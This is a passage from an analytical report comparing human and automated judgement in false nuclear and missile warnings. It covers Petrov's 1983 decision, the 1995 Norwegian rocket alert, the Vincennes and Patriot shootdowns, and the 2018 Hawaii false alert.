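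Much of the story rests on Petrov's word. The incident stayed secret until the 1990s, when a retired general, Yuri Votintsev, mentioned it in his memoirs. Chatham House drew its account mostly from interviews with Petrov. Podvig found some other evidence of the alarm in a semi-official Russian history, which mentions a serious false alarm but dates it to July 1983. The defence minister had a "stern conversation" with the system's designer after the alarm. Only Petrov could describe his reasons and doubts, and he did so publicly a decade or more later, though Podvig sees no reason to disbelieve him.

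Petrov's answers about whether another officer would have done the same changed over time. In 2004 he told Libak that it was difficult to know. In 2013 he told the BBC that his colleagues were soldiers who had learned to obey orders, that he alone on the team had a civilian education, and that "they were lucky it was me". Bruce Blair, who knew him slightly, also thought that Petrov's training had not conditioned him to tick boxes and accept the computer's output.

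Podvig wrote in a 2005 memo that in Soviet incidents similar to Petrov's, it was mainly operators who prevented escalation, by questioning the accuracy of the sensor data. The memo does not describe these incidents, but if Podvig is right, other, less famous officers made much the same decision as Petrov.

### The objection to relying on Petrov

Petrov was not supposed to be on duty that night but was standing in for a friend, who according to Chatham House was ill. If his admirers are right that another officer would have confirmed the attack, then the Soviet safeguard depended on who was on shift. Software at least behaves the same way whoever is on duty, and engineers can test it in advance.

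The same independence of mind could lead an officer to dismiss a real attack. Petrov told the BBC that he thought the odds of a real attack were fifty-fifty. If those odds were correct, an officer who always reported a malfunction would be dismissing a real attack in half of such cases. The true odds were surely much lower, because the Soviet Union had never suffered a nuclear attack and Oko often failed. But at fifty-fifty, reporting a malfunction made sense only if wrongly confirming an attack was worse than wrongly denying one.

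A mistaken confirmation from Petrov would probably have been worse than a mistaken denial. A mistaken denial would have delayed the preliminary command, which mattered for the Soviet Union's ability to retaliate. But the officers above him had the same alert and would soon have had radar data. Anyone who thinks they would have corrected a mistaken confirmation should expect them to have corrected a mistaken denial too, though perhaps too late for some of the forces.

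Arguably, the Soviet Union should have trained more officers to think like Petrov. Chatham House recommends that commanders encourage duty officers to question their systems and include people with scientific backgrounds. The Soviet military's treatment of Petrov would have given other officers little reason to expect thanks for doubting the computer. Investigators reprimanded him for failing to fill in the logbook, and he never received the medal that a general had promised to recommend. Petrov later told the Moscow News that rewarding him would have meant blaming somebody else, above all the people who had developed the system.

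Whether operators question a warning also depends on the quality of their equipment, not just their training. Podvig points out in his memo that American operators had a much better warning system and might therefore have been less likely to question it if it failed badly. Petrov had good reason to doubt Oko because it was unreliable. A more accurate system would cause fewer false alarms, but its operators would have less practice at doubting it, so the few remaining errors could be harder to stop.

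### The Norwegian rocket

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a Black Brant XII rocket from Andøya, in northern Norway, to study the northern lights. It weighed about six tons, had four stages and was larger than any of the roughly 600 research rockets Norway had launched before.

Norway had told Russia about the launch. *Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces* (2005) published the full text of the note the Norwegian foreign ministry sent to embassies in Oslo on 21 December 1994. The note named the rocket, mentioned its four stages and listed the areas where each would fall. It gave no date because the scientists needed the right conditions, so the launch could take place on any morning between 15 January and 10 February. The note ended by saying that no reply was necessary, so Norway could not know whether the right people had read it. Higgins, in *How Boris saved the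 Kremlin*, adds that Norway issued a notice to airmen and announced the details by radio on the day of the launch.

The warning never reached the Russian radar crews. The usual account is that the note got lost in the Russian bureaucracy. Podvig's project suggests that somebody may instead have registered it without anyone noticing that this rocket would be much bigger than the others. A reader could tell this from the note only by knowing what a Black Brant XII was.

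A Washington Post article by David Hoffman, reprinted in the Congressional Record (Roberts (1998), in *NATO Expansion*), gives the most detailed account of what happened next. Radar operators detected a rocket that resembled an American submarine-launched missile, which could have reached Russia's missile submarine bases in five or six minutes. According to Nikolai Devyanin, who designed the Russian president's nuclear briefcase, the operators knew that they might be reprimanded for a false alarm, but they also remembered 1987, when a German teenager flew a light aircraft through Soviet air defences and landed in Red Square. They reported an unidentified missile with an unknown destination. A general on duty then decided that it was better to pass the alert on than to take the blame for a disaster.

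In Devyanin's account, the alert activated the briefcases of President Boris Yeltsin, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff, who talked by telephone while they followed the rocket on their screens. Within minutes the Russians could see it was heading away from their territory. It fell into the sea near Spitsbergen, as planned.

Every sensor worked in 1995, and the operators accurately reported an unidentified missile with an unknown destination. The alarm started because an organisation failed to deliver or understand a letter giving notice of the launch. In some accounts, the computers played a larger part. Nikolai Sokov, a former Russian diplomat quoted in Russia Matters' *This Week in History* (2020), wrote that they classified the rocket as a combat missile and automatically sent the warning up to Yeltsin's briefcase. If so, the computers also made an error, but the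 mishandled notice still explains why nobody was ready to correct it.

Replacing the radar crew with software would not have helped, because the software would not have had Norway's letter either. A better use of automation would be to send launch notices in a standard electronic form, require an acknowledgement, and display each notice beside any radar track that matches it. But software should not dismiss the track by itself. Norway's letter covered seven hours a day for 27 days, and if a program had ignored every rocket from that direction during those hours, an enemy submarine could have timed its launch to avoid triggering a warning.

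Chatham House found that Russia and Norway still had no permanent centre for exchanging such notices more than 25 years after the launch. Moscow and Washington had agreed to set up centres of this kind in 1987.

### How dangerous was it?

Peter Pry, a former CIA official, called the 1995 incident "the single most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age". Blair said that Russian forces had received a signal to increase their readiness. But Vladimir Dvorkin, who directed a Russian military research institute, saw no danger at all, and Sokov wrote that the alert reportedly did not even reach the crews at the missile bases.

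The alert may not have reached Yeltsin that day. He said it did, and boasted the day after the launch that he had used his briefcase for the first time. But his army was doing badly in Chechnya, which gave him reason to remind the world of his nuclear weapons. He also told journalists that somebody might have been testing Russia's defences, and the Russian account wrongly described the rocket as small and stealthy. Higgins reported about a week later that some Western military observers suspected Yeltsin of inventing the briefcase story.

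Podvig wrote in 2005 that the 1995 alarm seemed to have gone to the top of the chain of command. In 2020, however, he told Russia Matters that it was highly unlikely to have reached Yeltsin, and that the military might have staged the scene with the nuclear briefcase a day later. He rated the danger at 3 out of 10.

With no official record, Yeltsin's part in the 1995 alert remains unproven. Whichever version is true, the low estimates of the danger are more convincing than Pry's, because there was only one rocket, its path soon showed that it was harmless, and relations with the United States were fairly good. Devyanin's account of the operators is still worrying, because in it both the crew and the general passed the alert upwards partly to protect themselves. An officer who cared more about blame than about the evidence could have done the same in Petrov's place. When operators act this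 way, having a person at each level adds delay but little judgement.

### Why famous rescues are poor evidence

Petrov's decision and the 1995 alert are famous, but they are not a random sample of false warnings. People are more likely to retell the story of an officer who defied a computer and was right than that of an officer who passed on a false alarm, which a colleague then dismissed after checking a radar.

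Suppose, for illustration, that a warning system produces 100 false alarms. Operators stop 60 and pass on the other 40, which later checks stop. Half of the operators' successes eventually become public, but only one in twenty of their failures do. The public knows of 30 successes and 2 failures, and concludes that operators catch 94% of false alarms, when the true figure is 60%.

Nobody can correct the Soviet record in this way, because the total number of false alarms is unknown. Podvig says that they "happened all the time", and that the Soviet Union apparently had its own accident with a training tape in the 1970s, similar to newspaper accounts of the 1979 NORAD incident. There is no public information on who or what stopped the Soviet one. The American conference counts from 1979 and 1980 are better evidence because they include alerts too minor to be written about.

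The record is also incomplete in a way that no archive could fix, because if a false alarm had led to nuclear war, there might be nobody left to study it. Every false alarm available for study therefore ended without war, and that would be true whether the safeguards were excellent or war was avoided by luck. Petrov's scepticism, like that of the NORAD officers, was never tested against a real attack.

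Selection bias also affects the machines' reputation. Every account of that night in September 1983 includes the computer's mistake. If the second viewing angle and the new filters have since stopped other reflections from setting off the siren, there was no officer's decision for journalists to report.

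## Two air defence failures: USS Vincennes in 1988 and Patriot in 2003

Air defence crews, like nuclear warning crews, have very little time to decide whether a track on a screen is an attack. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner after members of its crew reported that the climbing aircraft was descending. In March and April 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British jet and an American one after their computers showed incoming missiles.

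These conventional systems differ from nuclear warning in ways that limit the comparison. Their crews have much less time. The Vincennes had the airliner on its radar for seven minutes, and the Patriot crew that fired at the British jet had about one minute to decide. Air defence crews also fire the weapons themselves, sometimes without anyone more senior checking the evidence. They work among heavy air traffic and meet real attackers fairly often, so an inquiry can count their successes as well as their mistakes. The consequences of a mistake are also local. These three shootdowns killed about 293 people, whereas a mistaken nuclear launch could kill millions. A rate of false alarms that an air defence commander might accept would therefore be far too high for nuclear warning.

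### The airliner that was climbing

The Vincennes carried Aegis, a combat system whose long-range radar and computers can follow many aircraft at once. Its tapes recorded the course, speed and altitude of each one. In the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), Rear Admiral William Fogarty compared the tapes with the crew's testimony.

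The Vincennes had opened fire on Iranian gunboats four minutes before Flight 655 took off for Dubai. The flight left 27 minutes late from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that airliners shared with the Iranian military. Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters there, and intelligence reports had warned of an attack over the 4 July weekend. The year before, an Iraqi aircraft had mistakenly attacked another American ship, the USS Stark. American commanders had since told their captains that they did not have to wait to be shot at before firing, which made a missed attack less likely and a false alarm more likely.

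The crew first labelled the airliner "unknown, assumed enemy". An operator then queried its transponder through the "identification friend or foe" (IFF) system, in which an aircraft automatically answers a coded radio signal. Airliners answer in a civilian mode, while military aircraft also have military modes. The operator saw a military code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s, and told the rest of the room that the aircraft was an F-14.

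Aegis itself attached only a civilian code to the track. According to Fogarty, the operator's equipment checked for replies at a fixed distance, even as the selected aircraft moved. For almost 90 seconds it kept checking the area around Bandar Abbas, where a military aircraft on the ground could have replied. The operator drew the wrong conclusion, but the design of the equipment made this an easy mistake.

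The errors about altitude are harder to explain, because the correct figure was on the operators' consoles:

| Distance from the ship (nautical miles) | Altitude recorded by Aegis (feet) | What various crew members recalled |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 8,400 | 12,000 |
| 15 | 11,000 | 11,000; 7,700 |
| 12 | 12,370 | Hearing that it had dropped by 5,000 or 6,000 |
| 10 (missiles launched) | 12,950 | 10,000 and falling; 7,800 |
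| 8 (first missile hit) | 13,500 | 7,000 |

The airliner climbed steadily from take-off until the first missile hit it, and stayed inside its assigned air corridor. All of the roughly 290 people on board died. After the battle, the Vincennes's crew reported that the aircraft had been at 7,800 feet and descending. Admiral William Crowe, Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, initially told the public much the same, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

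Fogarty concluded that the 7,800 feet probably came from an altitude Aegis showed 33 seconds after the missile hit, when the wreckage was falling. At least one crew member had apparently seen this correct number and later remembered it as coming from before the launch. Some of the errors in the table may therefore be errors of memory. But the tactical information coordinator, who reported on air tracks over the ship's internal voice circuit, testified to announcing a falling altitude during the last few miles before launch, and others remembered hearing it.

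### Stress and expectation

Fogarty asked a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist to explain the gap between the tapes and the testimony. They suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person who is convinced of a story unconsciously distorts new information to fit it. The coordinator was sure that the track was an F-14 on its way to attack, and an attacker might well descend. Conditions in the room probably made mistakes more likely. One of the ship's guns had jammed, so the ship turned violently at 30 knots to keep the other gun pointed at the gunboats, and books and equipment fell off the desks. The coordinator worried that the gunboats were distracting everyone from the aircraft, used every gap on the circuit to report the aircraft, and was shouting by the end.

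Recent experience also supported the coordinator's expectation. In the month before the shootdown, American ships in the area had challenged 150 aircraft by radio, of which 125 were Iranian military aircraft and only two were airliners. Judging by those figures, a challenged aircraft was likely to be military. But more than a thousand airliners a week crossed the Gulf, and ten civilian flights were due to leave Bandar Abbas that day. The base rate therefore depended heavily on which aircraft the crew counted.

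The medical team reached Bahrain only after the hearings had closed, so nobody tested the scenario fulfilment interpretation. Fogarty also suggested that the coordinator may have called out only the range, which others took for the altitude, or may have swapped the two numbers when reading the console. General George Crist, who reviewed the investigation, wrote that the coordinator had reported the aircraft losing 1,000 feet per mile. This fits Fogarty's suggestion, because the range falls by one mile for every mile the aircraft approaches, and anyone who mistook miles of range for thousands of feet would get exactly that rate. Stress could still explain why nobody noticed the mistake.

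Several people could have caught the error. The ship's senior air warfare officer had the correct altitude on a console in front of him but relied on the coordinator's reports, and said afterwards, "I had no reason to doubt them". Captain Rogers, who commanded the ship, was watching the gunboats on a large screen that could not show altitude in real time. One officer saw the aircraft climbing, jumped up and said that it might be an airliner. Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge this, but no one acted on the warning.

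Two operators on another ship, the frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, judged the track to be an airliner, and their captain decided that it was no threat. They had an easier task, because nobody was attacking their ship and the aircraft was not heading for it. Still, their success suggests that having people read the data did not make the Vincennes crew's error inevitable.

### What Aegis could have decided alone

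Fogarty concluded that Rogers "might not have engaged" if he had relied only on the information from Aegis. This is the strongest point for automation in the case, but the officers who reviewed the report disagreed about how much the wrong altitude mattered. Crist thought the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Crowe doubted it, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still have attacked, and without the F-14 label the track would have remained "assumed hostile". Crist's view seems a little more convincing. Rogers had planned to fire at 20 miles but held off because the aircraft was emitting no radar signals, so he was still weighing the evidence.

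However, Aegis could not tell an airliner from a fighter. Its operators could not judge an aircraft's size from the radar, and Crowe pointed out that nobody had advertised the system as able to identify aircraft types. Iranian military aircraft sometimes used civilian codes and followed civilian air routes. A program deciding whether to fire would have been dealing with an unidentified aircraft that had come from a partly military airfield, was flying straight at the ship and was not answering its warnings. Whether it fired would have depended on the threshold someone had set for firing.

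The case therefore supports using computers to show the captain the altitude directly, instead of having people relay it over a crowded voice circuit. It gives much less support to letting computers decide whether to shoot.

### How a Tornado became a missile

The Patriot is a ground-based system for shooting down aircraft and missiles. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who began working on it in the late 1970s, describes its two operating modes in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In semi-automatic mode a human must approve every launch, while in automatic mode the system launches on its own unless a human stops it.

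Engineers adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for shooting down nuclear missiles. Safeguard would have intercepted missiles at the edge of space during a nuclear war, when commanders would have tolerated a great deal of risk. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, among friendly aircraft, where a computer has far more opportunities to misclassify something.

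On 22 March 2003 a British Tornado was returning from Iraq to its base in Kuwait. As it began to descend, a Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The crew believed a missile was heading for them and fired in self-defence, killing both airmen. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry, concluded that the crew had followed the rules.

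The classification criteria were much too broad. Programmers had based them on the many anti-radiation missiles in use around the world instead of the ones Iraq was likely to have, and a Tornado coming in to land met them. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, Iraq fired no anti-radiation weapons. If so, every anti-radiation missile alert during the invasion was false.

The absence of an IFF reply was also one of the criteria. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably in its power supply, and no warning appeared in the cockpit. The battery had not loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted type of IFF that all coalition aircraft used. The inquiry counted the missing codes as a contributory factor, but they may have made no difference. There is no firm evidence that the Tornado answered any IFF query during its mission, and a transponder without power could not have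 replied in any mode. If the power did fail, that single fault disabled both the encrypted check and its unencrypted alternative, making it a common-cause failure.

A better view of the surrounding air traffic might still have saved the aircraft. But the battery's communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States, so its crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery.

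The Ministry of Defence says the crew had about a minute to decide. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives less than ten seconds, perhaps counting from a later point. The British inquiry thought a short delay would have helped, because the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But a crew that believes a missile is heading for its radar has a strong reason not to wait. The Army had also trained Patriot crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, and had given them little practice at recognising false alarms.

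### The order that fired at an F/A-18

After losing the Tornado, commanders wanted targets checked again before any launch. They kept the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so no missile could be fired until someone made the launchers ready.

On 2 April 2003 a Patriot computer reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. According to Hawley's 2017 account, engineers later blamed electromagnetic interference between radars. The officer directing the batteries wanted only to prepare and ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", but either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired. The interceptor used its own seeker to search for the missile, but found a US Navy F/A-18 instead and hit it, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

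Official accounts put more of the responsibility on people. Newdick (2026) reports in *Friendly-Fire Incidents Are Nothing New In Modern Air Warfare* that two batteries and their command centre each mistook the jet for a missile, and the centre ordered the launch. Newdick quotes a summary of the military investigation, which says the operators became "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile".

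The two accounts disagree about whether the officer meant to fire, but in both of them a safeguard made matters worse. If Hawley is right, the standby rule meant that an order to get ready had the effect of an order to shoot. If the summary is right, the operators treated agreement between two Patriot batteries as confirmation, although both used the same kind of radar and software and could easily make the same mistake. In nuclear warning, dual phenomenology is meant to prevent this kind of false confirmation.

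### Two mistakes in 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence secretary, judged Patriot's missile defence in Iraq a substantial success. Patriot batteries fired at all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened defended areas and almost certainly stopped every one.

American Patriot units fired at only eleven targets, and two of them, or 18%, were coalition aircraft. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties over the same thirty days, so the units shot down one for every 20,500 flights. Enemy missiles were so rare compared with friendly flights that even this tiny error rate produced a large share of false targets. Real attacks are rarer still in nuclear warning, so this problem is worse there.

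The panel described Patriot's operation as largely automatic, which suited heavy missile attacks but not airspace crowded with friendly aircraft. It recommended giving operators more control. It also found that encrypted IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had properly fixed the problem.

Hawley agrees that a mass attack by ballistic missiles could overwhelm people who had to approve each shot, but he objects to using the same mode everywhere. He also doubts that an operator who only watches an automated system can reliably step in at the right moment. The general in charge of Army air defence described the job to him as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

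### Misreading the machine and deferring to it

On the Vincennes, the computer had the right altitude, but crew members passed on the wrong one. In the Patriot cases, the computer reported missiles that were not there, and operators showed automation bias by accepting its reports. The two failures seem to need opposite remedies, since the crews could have saved the airliner by relying more on the computer and the Tornado by doubting it more.

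The two crews acted in similar ways. The air warfare officer on the Vincennes trusted experienced colleagues, much as the Patriot crews trusted their software, because neither had seemed unreliable before. Both crews also took a missing reply as a sign of hostility. The airliner's pilot was probably too busy to monitor the distress frequency the ship was using for its warnings, and the Tornado's crew did not know that their transponder had failed. An automated system can easily repeat this mistake if its rules count a missing reply as evidence of an attack.

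The Patriot crews had less chance to become sceptical of their system than Stanislav Petrov, who had spent weeks debugging the Soviet warning computer. Tests before the war had shown that Patriot could misclassify tracks, but Hawley (2007) found that the Army never included this information in training for the operators who were supposed to catch such errors.

Removing the operators would therefore have affected the two cases differently. On the Vincennes, it would have eliminated the voice reports that wrongly described a climbing aircraft as descending, though the program might have fired anyway. In the Tornado case, it would probably have changed nothing, because the Patriot crew did what the computer indicated. Patriot stopped the real missiles in 2003 and also shot down two friendly jets, and this record is a fair guide to how an automated system performs when its operators add little.

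### What changed, and whether it worked

Fogarty recommended a way to show altitude on the large screens, query equipment that follows the selected aircraft, and training that includes simulated airliners among the attackers. The defence secretary approved the recommendations, as modified by the reviewing officers, in August 1988. The effect of the changes is hard to measure, because a warship that never shoots down another airliner may simply have faced less dangerous conditions.

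In a more recent case, on 22 December 2024, the USS Gettysburg, another Aegis cruiser, shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea after identifying it as a cruise missile. Both crew members ejected and survived. Task & Purpose reports that a second missile narrowly missed another jet, and that the Navy called the incident "preventable" and thought physiological and psychological factors may have impaired the crew's understanding of events. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) describes a voice on the radio calling "Stop shooting at us", and investigators found that the battle watch captain gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes. This was a different mistake from the one in 1988, and one loss is little evidence of how often Aegis crews get it right, but better equipment had evidently not removed the problem of stress.

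After the Tornado inquiry, British commanders recommended a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure and a check of each aircraft's transponder after take-off. Both measures address a specific fault and should work if crews carry them out.

The US Army changed more about Patriot. It added oversight of decisions to fire, put incidents like those of 2003 into its training, and taught operators how to question the computer's classifications. It also tried a new coordination centre, modelled on the combat information centres of Aegis cruisers, to give crews a wider view of air traffic. The crew of the Vincennes had lost track of an airliner's altitude in one of those centres, so a wider view was unlikely to be enough by itself.

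When the Army tested this arrangement with corrected software in about 2006, the crews still shot down simulated friendly aircraft too often, according to Hawley (2007). The Army had trained the crews poorly beforehand, so the test was not a fair trial of the software. But in 2017 Hawley wrote that similar errors still occurred in tests of later upgrades, especially when events departed from the script. He also noted that the Army had not made the training much longer. Hawley was not a neutral observer, because he had warned the Army about Patriot's automatic mode in 1992, but the Defense Science Board reached similar conclusions about the 2003 shootdowns.

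A much simpler change did the most to protect friendly aircraft in 2003. After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force barred Patriot crews from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to ask, so the rule largely ended Patriot's role in the war. The batteries fired at no more friendly aircraft, but Iraq also fired no more ballistic missiles at them, so nobody found out whether permission would have come in time.

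## The false missile alert in Hawaii in 2018

At 8:07 a.m. on 13 January 2018, a state official in Hawaii sent a false warning of an incoming ballistic missile to phones, televisions and radios across the islands. The warning went to the public rather than to nuclear commanders, but it is the clearest recent case of a person starting a missile false alarm, so it is a good test of what removing that person would have achieved.

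The official was a warning officer at the Hawaii Emergency Management Agency, in the office that sends alerts. Officers there interpret much less than operators at NORAD. Hawaii has no sensors that can detect a launch, so the officers wait for a secure call from US Pacific Command, the military headquarters for the region, and then work through a checklist.

North Korea had fired 15 missiles in 2017 and tested a nuclear weapon, so the Hawaii Emergency Management Agency had built a system for warning people quickly. *Hawaii False Missile Alert* (2025), the Senate Commerce Committee's record of an April 2018 hearing in Honolulu, includes testimony from the agency's director, Major General Arthur Logan. He expected a North Korean missile to take about 20 minutes to arrive, and the military to need the first five to work out where it was heading.

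### A drill that sounded real

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which sets technical rules for emergency alerts, and the state both investigated the incident. *False Emergency Alert in Hawaii* (Wiley, 2018) presented the FCC's preliminary findings. The midnight shift had already run a missile drill that night without trouble. Its supervisor decided to run another, unannounced, during the handover to the day shift, because a real attack would be hard to handle then. She mentioned it to the day supervisor a few minutes beforehand, but the day supervisor thought the drill was for the departing shift and so was not in the room to oversee it.

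At 8:05 the midnight supervisor telephoned the warning officers, pretending to be Pacific Command, and played a recording. It began and ended with "exercise, exercise, exercise", but the rest followed the script of a real alert and included the sentence "This is not a drill". Three officers heard it on a speakerphone. The officer at the alert computer later wrote that he had heard "This is not a drill" but not "exercise", though his colleagues all understood that it was a drill.

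The state's written inquiry, *False Ballistic Missile Alert Investigation for January 13, 2018* (Oliveira, 2018), says the officer claimed to have heard "This is not a drill." But Oliveira confirmed on the day of publication that the supervisor's message had included those words, according to *False Missile Alert Investigation Released, Miyagi Resigns* (Yoshioka, 2018).

The officer opened a drop-down menu that listed both "Test missile alert" and "Missile alert", and chose the second. He clicked yes at the prompt "Are you sure that you want to send this Alert?" A minute later his own phone sounded, the first sign in the room that the alert had gone to the public.

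Phone companies and broadcasters have no discretion to question the alerts they receive, according to *Hawaii False Missile Alert* (McGinnis, 2018), the FCC's written testimony to the Senate. The four national carriers passed this one on within seconds, as did most broadcasters. A few stations did not relay it because they had not set their equipment to forward such messages automatically. Officials regarded this as a fault to correct, which is reasonable for real alerts.

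### Wrong button or wrong belief?

Governor David Ige first said that an employee had "pushed the wrong button", according to Fortune's *Hawaii False Missile Alert* (2018). If the officer's written statement is true, he pushed the button intentionally because he believed a missile was coming.

The FCC could not question him about this because he refused an interview. He had an obvious reason to prefer the second version, which shifts some of the blame to the recording. But he had remembered the recording's wording correctly, and Oliveira found that he had confused drills with real events at least twice before. The FCC accepted in its final report that he had believed the threat was real, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *FCC's final report on false missile alert cites human error and poor safeguards*, and that seems the more likely explanation.

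The right remedy depends on whether the person sending the alert selected the wrong menu item by accident or believed that a missile was coming. A clearer menu helps prevent the accident, but it also makes it easier for someone who mistakenly believes in the threat to send the real alert.

### Thirty-eight minutes

People recognised the mistake almost immediately. Logan told the governor at 8:09 that the alert was false. Yet the correction did not reach phones until 8:45:

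| Time | What people did |
|---|---|
| 8:07 | The officer sent the alert |
| 8:10 | Logan contacted Pacific Command, which confirmed that there had been no launch |
| 8:12 | The agency cancelled further transmission of the alert |
| 8:20 | The agency posted a correction on social media |
| 8:27 | Staff met to discuss sending a correction through the alert system |
| 8:30 | They telephoned the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which runs the national alert system |
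| 8:31 | An official logged in to write the correction |
| 8:45 | The correction went to phones, televisions and radios |

The cancellation at 8:12 stopped the alert from reaching more phones, but it did not remove the messages people had already received or tell them that there was no missile. According to Oliveira, a supervisor told the officer to cancel the alert, but the officer sat there without responding, and a colleague took over his mouse and canceled it.

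The agency had no correction ready to send. Its planning staff had already pointed out that the checklist needed an "all clear" message, but nobody had added one. Staff also wrongly believed they had to consult FEMA first. The call took little time, and once they got through, everyone agreed within 45 seconds on the type of message to use, although some people at the hearing blamed the misunderstanding for much of the delay. Staff did not meet to discuss a correction until twenty minutes had passed, and writing and sending it took another fourteen.

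Meanwhile, callers jammed the agency's telephone lines. A second state review, *All-Hazards Preparedness Improvement Action Plan and Report* (Hara, 2018), reports that the agency's website received more than 40,000 hits in three minutes and crashed five minutes later. The governor did not share the correction on Twitter until 8:24 because he did not know his password.

### Why the alert did not deceive military commanders

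Information about a real launch would travel from the military's sensors to Pacific Command and then to Hawaii. The false alert started in Hawaii, at the end of that chain, and went out to the public. It put no false data into the sensors or computers that commanders rely on, which had detected nothing. Wiley noted that when Logan called at 8:10, he was telling Pacific Command something it already knew.

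Pacific Command's operations centre did not receive the alert directly, because its equipment could not receive text messages. The command has since arranged for the centre to get the state's alerts by email. This should help it deny a false alert sooner, provided that staff never mistake a state alert for evidence of a launch.

Rear Admiral Patrick Piercey of Pacific Command told the Senate Commerce Committee that a duty officer saw the false alert on a phone and sounded the sirens at the Pearl Harbor base and at a naval communications site in Wahiawa. The rules required the officer to check with another duty officer first, but the officer did not. Piercey called this the wrong decision but did not want to "squash initiative", since officers sometimes have to act in situations the procedures don't anticipate.

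The sirens made the false alert more convincing. Colleen Hanabusa, who represented Hawaii in Congress, recalled a television banner reading "PACOM confirms" (PACOM was U.S. Pacific Command) and blamed the sirens for it. Viewers would have taken the banner as confirmation from the people with the sensors, but the sirens and the phone alert both came from the same click.

### What would have prevented it?

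The causes include individual errors, poor procedures and poor software. In the table, "remove the officer" means software would forward Pacific Command's warnings directly to the public. The last row covers the delay in correcting the alert, and the other rows cover the alert itself.

| Cause | Remove the officer | Add a second person | Redesign the software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual error: the officer took the drill for an attack | Yes | Very probably | Not with clearer labels alone |
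| Individual error: the supervisor played a contradictory recording | Yes, because a colleague's phone call could not trigger an alert | Probably, if someone had checked the recording | Yes, if the system supplied a fixed recording for drills |
| Poor procedure: a surprise drill without the day supervisor | Yes | Yes, if the supervisor had to approve the alert | Perhaps, if officers practised on a separate computer |
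| Poor software: one menu and one prompt for tests and real alerts | Yes, though tests of the new link could cause similar trouble | Probably | Yes for a slip, no for a mistaken belief |
| Poor procedure: no plan for correcting a false alert | No | No | Yes, with a correction ready to send |

Removing the officer does well in this table partly because the table covers only one incident, in which Pacific Command made no error. If it had issued a mistaken warning, the new software would have sent it to every phone in the state. Engineers would also have to test the link, and test messages can enter live systems, as simulated data entered NORAD's in 1979.

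A second person would very probably have prevented the alert, because only one officer misunderstood the drill. McGinnis was confident that requiring another officer's approval would have been enough. The other officers had noticed the word "exercise" in the recording, but if it had been left out, two officers could have made the same mistake. Hara found that only some shifts required two people to send a missile alert, and that the software did not enforce the rule. Enforcement matters because an officer can skip a required check, as the duty officer did in the Pearl Harbor siren incident.

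The software could have guarded better against error. Wiley found that other agencies commonly kept live alerts on a separate login screen or in a separate program, and used colours or watermarks to mark tests. Hawaii's software showed the same prompt for tests and live alerts, and gave the officer no chance to reread the text. Oliveira recommended a prompt that required the officer to confirm sending a "Real World Ballistic Missile Alert". That would have caught an accidental click. It might also have made an officer who mistakenly believed the threat was real pause, but probably only briefly.

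Frequent drills also gave people many chances to make this mistake. Oliveira counted 26 earlier drills that ended properly. McAvoy reports in *Botched Hawaii missile alert prompts advice on alert drills* that the agency ran six in the eight days before the alert, a pace of about 270 a year. If each drill had only a one-in-a-thousand chance of ending in a real alert, the chance of at least one false alert in a year would be about 24%. Hawaii had never faced a missile attack, so officers would use the missile checklist almost entirely for practice. Making practice safe was therefore at least as important as making the real alert fast.

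The state fired the officer, and the agency's administrator, Vern Miyagi, resigned (Honolulu Civil Beat, *Hawaii Fires Man Who Sent Out False Missile Alert; Top Administrator Resigns*, 2018). Colleagues had worried about the officer's work for more than ten years, and managers had left him in the job. But the FCC's *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency January 13, 2018 False Alert* concluded that reasonable safeguards would have prevented both the alert and the long delay in correcting it. The lack of safeguards is the better explanation, because any office that runs day and night for years will sometimes have a confused or unsuitable person at the computer.

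### What Hawaii changed

The agency stopped its missile drills and required that supervisors get advance notice of any future ones. It also required two authorised officers to approve every alert and every test. It prepared a correction that staff could send through the same system as the alert, and added a step to the checklist for notifying the agency's press officer. Pacific Command added the agency to its classified conference call about missile launches, so that the state would learn of a real launch from two sources.

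The software changes took longer. In February Hara rated the work on enforcing the two-person rule as half done and recorded no progress on a separate computer for drills. By April the supplier had given test and live alerts different colours, but Logan said his agency was still working with the supplier on enforcing the rule. The FCC also advised government workers everywhere to avoid the phrase "this is not a drill" during drills, according to the Associated Press' *Botched Hawaii Missile Alert Prompts Advice on Alert Drills* (2018).

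### The NHK alert in Japan

Three days after the Hawaii alert, on 16 January, the Japanese public broadcaster NHK reported on its website and phone app that North Korea appeared to have launched a missile, and told people to take shelter. The government had issued no warning. NHK told iMediaEthics that staff had operated the equipment wrongly and sent the missile alert instead of another news item (*Japanese public broadcaster NHK tweets fake North Korean missile alert*, 2018).

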